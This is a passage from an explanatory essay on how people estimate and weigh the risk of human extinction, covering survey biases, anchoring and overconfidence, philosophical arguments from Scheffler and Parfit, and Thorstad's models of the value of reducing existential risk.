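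A talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much self-selection can affect estimates. Nate Soares presented the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered both times. Even before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023.

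Besides self-selection, differences between the surveys may help explain this gap. Respondents to the Harvard question were told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. They also chose from seven ranges, with 40–60% in the middle and a single option for everything below 5%, while the researchers typed in their own numbers. The researchers also answered more than two years earlier.

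After the talk, the median rose to between 60% and 80%. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because the arguments were new to them, or because they were easier to persuade. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study.

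Self-selection can lower estimates as well. Kestin and Soares note that people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to think their work is safe. Estimates from a survey of AI researchers could then be too low for the same reason that estimates from a survey of AI safety researchers could be too high.

### Numbers that stick

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 15 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People started from a number they knew was random and didn't move far enough from it. Paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

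Anchoring also occurred in later experiments with absurd numbers. Researchers asked people whether Einstein first visited the United States before or after 1215, then asked them for the correct year. The effect was as large as with a plausible year such as 1905.

Anchoring can raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk, because people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have already seen. The closest thing to a test of this for extinction is the tournament's survey of graduates. Estimates fell sharply when the organisers added examples of rare events, but the organisers also changed the scale. Published estimates are probably anchors too. Someone who has read Ord's estimate of one in six may start there and settle on 10%, while someone who first reads one in a million may find even 1% alarmist.

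### Confidence in extreme figures

In a 1977 study, people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. Their accuracy matched their confidence only when they gave low odds.

| Odds of being right | Accuracy those odds imply | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | At least 99.9999% | 90% |

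This overconfidence is among the most consistent findings in the field. A 1982 review of 34 experiments found it almost everywhere. Experts show it too: seven leading engineers each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would fail, and none of the ranges contained it. Training reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. In one study, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, so they should have been wrong 2% of the time. They were wrong 34% of the time before training and 19% after it.

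Overconfidence makes small probabilities too small and large ones too large. Imagine a scientist who calculates that a new technology has a one in a million chance of causing extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance that her calculation contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would then be one in 1,000. The total risk is:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

This is about one in 90,000, or 11 times her original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made this kind of mistake when they overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients, lithium-7, and so underestimated its power.

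At the other extreme, Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. If Yampolskiy is overconfident, his estimate should be lower. Yudkowsky admits he made a similar error when he gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, a statement he later called gibberish.

None of this gives a formula for correcting estimates. The people in the 1977 study were answering from memory, and their 10% error rate doesn't mean that every one-in-a-million estimate should be raised to 10%. As Yudkowsky points out, a lottery company can correctly calculate the chance of winning as one in 100 million. The correction should be small when an estimate comes from plentiful data, as with large asteroids, and larger when it comes from a chain of arguments.

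### Conclusions people want to reach

People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, when people dislike a conclusion, they ask whether the evidence forces them to accept it; when they like it, they ask whether the evidence allows them to. In a study published in 2000, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students balanced arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students' views became more extreme, especially among those who knew most about politics.

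Motivated reasoning can lower or raise estimates, depending on what someone wants to believe. Most people don't want to believe that their children will die, so Yudkowsky expects them to look harder for arguments that humanity will survive. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to do the same. But a researcher whose grants, friendships and reputation depend on the danger being taken seriously has reasons to conclude that it is large.

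The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI risk is a partial test of motivated reasoning. After eight weeks of argument, the estimates of the sceptics and the worried group had moved slightly closer together. If motivated reasoning had worked as it did on the students, they should have moved further apart. Perhaps people who volunteer to argue with their opponents for weeks are unusually open-minded, or perhaps written records and long discussions discourage one-sided thinking.

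Dividing a risk into steps doesn't prevent motivated reasoning either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a table of illustrative scenarios that combine four probabilities to match well-known estimates. One scenario, with one probability of 20% and three of 10%, gives the superforecasters' 0.38%. Another, with one of 50% and three of 1%, gives 0.01%, in line with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the risk is negligible. The table helps readers see what each side might believe, but it also shows how easily someone can choose probabilities that produce the total they want.

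Feelings about a technology can have a similar effect, even when people have no wish to reach a particular conclusion. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. In a 2000 study, people who were told that a technology such as nuclear power had greater benefits also judged it less risky, though they had learned nothing about its risks. When told that it was riskier, people judged its benefits to be smaller. Yudkowsky says he once expected AI to bring greater benefits than any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. After studying it in detail, he still expected those benefits, but AI had become his greatest worry.

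### Why the biases can't be added up

Most of the biases in Yudkowsky's chapter seem to lower estimates of extinction, but their combined effect could still be to raise them. If three biases each halve an estimate and a fourth multiplies it by ten, the estimate ends up 25% too high (10/8 = 1.25). To know the overall direction, researchers would have to measure how strong each bias is when people think about extinction and how the biases affect one another, which they have hardly begun to do.

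Several biases can also either raise or lower estimates, depending on the circumstances. Because of availability, a person may overestimate the risk just after seeing a disaster film and underestimate it a year later. A question's wording can also change the answers enormously, as it did with the graduates, so correcting a bias that halves an estimate won't reveal what people believe, let alone what they ought to believe.

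Better experiments could measure how much each bias changes people's estimates, but without a correct figure for comparison, they couldn't show whether the change makes those estimates more accurate. For example, if a detailed story doubled the average estimate, the original might have been far too low and the doubled one closer to the truth.

Yudkowsky tells readers to "be very careful not to have too much fun accusing others of biases". Anyone who knows enough biases can find one in any argument they dislike, and so never has to change their mind. A sceptic could say that Yudkowsky has fallen for vivid stories and surrounded himself with people who agree with him. Yudkowsky could reply that the sceptic is like someone on a flood plain who can't imagine a flood bigger than the last one. Both could be right about each other, but neither would have learned anything about whether an engineered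 virus could kill everyone. Yudkowsky advises looking for factual mistakes in an argument first, and leaving the psychology alone if there are none. He writes that estimating the chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record.

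## How people weigh a risk they accept

Correcting people's biases might change how likely they think extinction is, but not necessarily how they act. People who accept that the risk is real may still live as if humanity will last, and whether that is a mistake depends partly on what they value.

### Projects that outlive their makers

The philosopher Scheffler (2012) writes in *The Afterlife* that he knows human life could end suddenly at any time, yet he normally takes it for granted that other people will go on living after he dies. He calls their survival "the afterlife", though he doesn't believe that people survive their own deaths. He argues that much of what people care about depends on others living on after them.

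Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to this just because they wouldn't live to see it. He expects many to lose interest in their work. Cancer research, for example, would have much less point, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people only until the asteroid struck. The same is true of political reform and new buildings, and fewer people would want children. Yet cancer researchers already know they may die before anyone finds a cure, and they keep working. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, other people's survival matters more to us than our own.

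Some of the horror in this case comes from the violent deaths of friends and family. Scheffler removes these with a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone can live to old age, but humanity will end with them. James imagines a rise in suicide and an apathy so general that the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. If it is true, people are less selfish than they seem, because they would see the absence of unborn strangers as a catastrophe, even though they don't see it as one that everyone now alive will die fairly soon.

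One objection is that people in the novel despair because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. A generation that had always known it was the last might accept this as calmly as people now accept their own deaths. Scheffler finds that hard to believe and suspects they would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive in both cases. A researcher who gave up on a cure could still nurse the sick, play music or look after her friends, and a person can only take on so many projects anyway. Scheffler admits that his evidence is conjecture about how people would react, so neither side can prove much.

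Even if he is right, his conclusion is about cases where extinction is certain and close. A cancer researcher who puts the risk at 5% still has about 95% of her usual reason to go to work. Taking humanity's survival for granted is therefore a harmless shortcut, except in decisions about the risk itself. His conjecture might also help explain low estimates of the risk, since people whose work depends on humanity's future have a motive to believe in it, but this is speculation.

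Scheffler's argument also doesn't require humanity to last forever. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day end. His despair is funny because the end is billions of years away. A 2021 review of Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books uses this example to argue that we should protect the future long enough to give our own values a chance, and leave the rest to later generations. On that view, people have a strong reason to prevent extinction this century but no duty to sacrifice everything for the distant future.

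### A priority, but not the first

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024), also released as *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, reports five studies of how people rank preventing extinction against other problems. The studies had 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American participant put the risk at 5% for this century, but the median answer to how high it would have to be before prevention became society's very highest priority was about 30%.

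Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but they saw it as one of several important issues. These views are consistent, because a person can think a 5% risk deserves much more money without thinking it should be the top priority.

Raising people's estimates might therefore change their priorities less than campaigners hope. Ord's estimate of one in six is about 17%, so someone with a threshold of 30% could accept it and still put another problem first. However, the two medians come from separate questions, and some people may have estimated a risk above their own threshold.

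A threshold of 30% may make sense even though the expected number of deaths is enormous at 5%, because priorities also depend on what money can achieve. A government that knows how to prevent malaria but has no idea how to make extinction less likely can reasonably pay for malaria nets first, even if it considers extinction the greater danger.

Coleman and colleagues also found that reasoned arguments did little to change people's priorities. This counts against the idea that people have simply overlooked something and would correct themselves once someone pointed it out. Their priorities could still be mistaken, because people can be as reluctant to give up a mistake as they are to give up a value.

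### Most of humanity, or all of it

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say the larger difference is between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for a very long time.

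Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction as part of a project with 2,507 participants. They changed "peace" to "no catastrophe", left out the nuclear war, and had the smaller catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. The table gives the share who chose the second, which implies that they saw extinction as uniquely bad.

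| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

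Parfit was right about most people. People who consider existential risk the most important cause think very differently (last column), but only 65 of them answered this question, and the researchers recruited them through effective altruism channels. The percentages exclude anyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, including a third of the students who received no further information.

Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the immediate victims. Killing 80% of eight billion people means 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only 1.6 billion. The immediate harm should be less prominent when the victims are zebras, for whom people probably feel less, or when humans become sterile, which kills nobody. More people found extinction uniquely bad in these versions, although the increase for sterility in the American sample was not statistically significant.

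Participants might have agreed with Parfit even less if they had been given his own numbers. Killing 99% of people means 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds 80 million. Some participants might also have doubted that the surviving 1% could recover, in which case the two wars would have much the same long-term result.

In the reminder, participants read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but that extinction would leave no future. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so many people apparently hadn't considered this. But some may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even after reading it, half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans disagreed with Parfit.

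### Neglect of scale or different values

People neglect scale when their concern doesn't grow with the number of lives at stake. Someone who would give $50 to save a thousand people and the same $50 to save a million is probably responding to the thought of people in danger and ignoring how many there are. Extinction could cause an extreme form of this neglect. Schubert and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate, which he calls conservative, that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives. That is more than a million times the number of people alive today, and nobody's concern could grow that much.

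The results are only partial evidence of this neglect. Participants who saw the first catastrophe as the larger loss were right about the number of deaths. They gave little weight to people who don't exist yet, which is an error only if those people matter morally.

Many participants may have doubted that lives that never happen count as a loss. In an earlier study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). If people lose nothing by never existing, the 10^16 missing lives are no reason to consider extinction uniquely bad. According to the New York Review article, even Ord sometimes took comfort when he was younger in the thought that the end of humanity might not be bad at all, because merely possible people can't suffer.

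On average, the American participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those with higher expectations judged extinction to be worse. In the main experiment, most people agreed with Parfit when the researchers told them the future would have no war, crime or sadness. People who disagree with him may therefore accept that the future matters but doubt that it will be so good.

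Schubert and colleagues also tested whether participants resist the first answer that comes to mind. People who scored higher were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and the researchers suggest that others might agree if they thought about it more carefully. Reasoned arguments failed in the studies by Coleman and colleagues, but the two results are compatible, because people can come to see extinction as uniquely bad and still rank its prevention behind more urgent problems.

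Answers about priority also depend on the question. When Schubert and colleagues asked the 183 Americans to compare funding for preventing extinction with funding for education, health care and social security, on average they favoured preventing extinction. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, so their answers may be a poor guide to what they would support if their own hospital had to close.

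### Why a higher risk might make people less patient

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer an economic explanation for why people neglect the risk of extinction. People discount future benefits partly because they may not live to enjoy them. Learning that extinction is more likely should therefore make them less patient, and so less willing to pay now for protection later.

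The model has two risks. Each year humanity dies out with probability *M*, and if it survives, each individual dies with probability *m*. A selfish person gives a benefit one year away this fraction of its present value:

(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)

For her, extinction is just another way to die. But suppose someone cares about her descendants as much as herself, and each death in her family is balanced by a birth. Then a family member will always be there to enjoy the benefit unless humanity ends, so the fraction becomes 1 − *M*.

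A family of this sort that had never considered extinction would value a benefit fifty years away as highly as one today. If it then learned that the risk is 1% a year, it would value the distant benefit at only 0.99^50, or about 61%, of that amount. The paradox in the title is that greater danger makes investing in a safer future less attractive.

The effect would be tiny at the level of risk most people report. A 5% risk over the century is less than 0.1% a year. Growiec and Prettner note that economists' models of whole economies typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year, and that experiments on individuals find an average of about 33%. Adding 0.1% to either rate would hardly matter. The effect could be larger for people who expect a 10% risk within a decade, which is about 1% a year. But the model describes how consistent people would behave, and the paper doesn't test it on real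 people.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believed that a particular measure would reduce the risk, they could support it and become more patient again. This exception may cover most of the cases that matter, since people usually pay for prevention because they believe it will work. A higher risk makes the future worth less, but it also leaves more risk for prevention to remove, and these two effects can cancel out exactly.

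### What one safer century is worth

The cancellation appears in a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses the model to challenge the common argument that humanity's future could be so large that even a small reduction in extinction risk is worth more than almost anything else people could do. Many who make this argument also believe that the risk is high, and Thorstad argues that the two views fit together badly.

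In the simplest version, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. Each century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people could remove all the risk from this century but none from later ones. Every term in the sum would lose one factor of (1 − *r*), so the total would rise to *v*/*r*. The gain is:

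*v*/*r* − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, eliminating this century's risk raises the expected value of the future from four centuries to five. If the risk is 0.1%, the value rises from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, because eliminating a higher risk improves the odds of survival more but saves a shorter expected future. Removing only a tenth of this century's risk adds a tenth of a century in both cases.

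A tenth of a century is still a great deal, equivalent to ten years of life for everyone on Earth, and Thorstad accepts that prevention may deserve more money than it gets. He disputes the claim that even minute reductions in risk are overwhelmingly important. Removing one trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century. Across eight billion people, that adds up to less than one year of one person's life, and lifting a few people out of poverty could easily do more good.

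More generous assumptions add little to the value of reducing risk while the risk stays high. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad lets the value of each century grow with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times the value of the first century if the risk is a constant 20%, but almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2%. If every century had the same value, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every century would add only five-ninths of a century's value.

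The gains become huge only if the risk becomes very low and stays there. The New York Review article calculates that permanently halving a risk of one in six per century would extend humanity's expected future from six centuries to twelve. Removing every human-made danger would leave only natural risks of one in 10,000 per century and extend the expected future to 10,000 centuries. The reviewer sees this as a reason to distrust the whole approach, because the safer humanity became, the more it would have to sacrifice for further safety.

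### The time of perils

People who believe that the risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly valuable usually expect the danger to pass, and the risk to stay low for a very long time if humanity survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but may yet learn to control it. Writers who warn against taking survival for granted this century therefore often rely on the idea that humanity will be almost permanent afterwards, although they give arguments for it.

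Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's existential risk, assuming that the risk stays at 20% per century during the time of perils and then falls.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

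The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do all she can to survive, because she has a 64% chance of a long life afterwards. The second is almost certain to die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the days she has.

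The bottom row is extremely demanding. Its later risk of 0.01% is no higher than Ord's figure for natural causes alone, so the risk from human-made dangers would have to be zero.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord thinks it could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a child does when growing up. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how this would reduce the risk from 20% to 0.1% or less, which is at least a 200-fold reduction. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to care equally about everyone in the world, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, so prevention would become at most about 20 times as important to it. This is only a rough guide, since the risk need not fall in proportion to how much governments care. Thorstad also doubts that voters would accept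 a government much more patient than they are.

The second reason is economic. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the risk may rise for several centuries but then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the threats that worry people most, engineered pathogens and AI, come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay.

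The third is settling other planets. Asteroids or supervolcanoes would be very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, but natural causes account for almost none of the risk in high estimates like Ord's. Thorstad suspects that a hostile AI in control of the Earth could also deal with a colony on Mars, and that people able to spread a pathogen across one planet could get it to another. Settlements around distant stars might be far enough apart to be safe, but they are many millennia in the future, and the time of perils has to be short.

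He sets aside, in a footnote, the argument that AI might itself end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger. The omission is large because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total risk estimate. If most of the danger lies in building the first systems more capable than people, it could be over within a century or two, for better or worse. But an authority that powerful might also become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

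Thorstad's objections weaken the case for a time of perils, but people don't have to be confident in one for prevention to be very valuable. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, worth 160*v*, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever, which makes the same reduction worth 0.1*v*. The expected gain is:

0.1 × 160*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v* ≈ 16*v*

That is still 160 times the gain under constant risk. To bring the gain down to a single century, she would have to give the favourable case a probability of about 0.6%. Gaps in the arguments for that case may not justify a figure that low.
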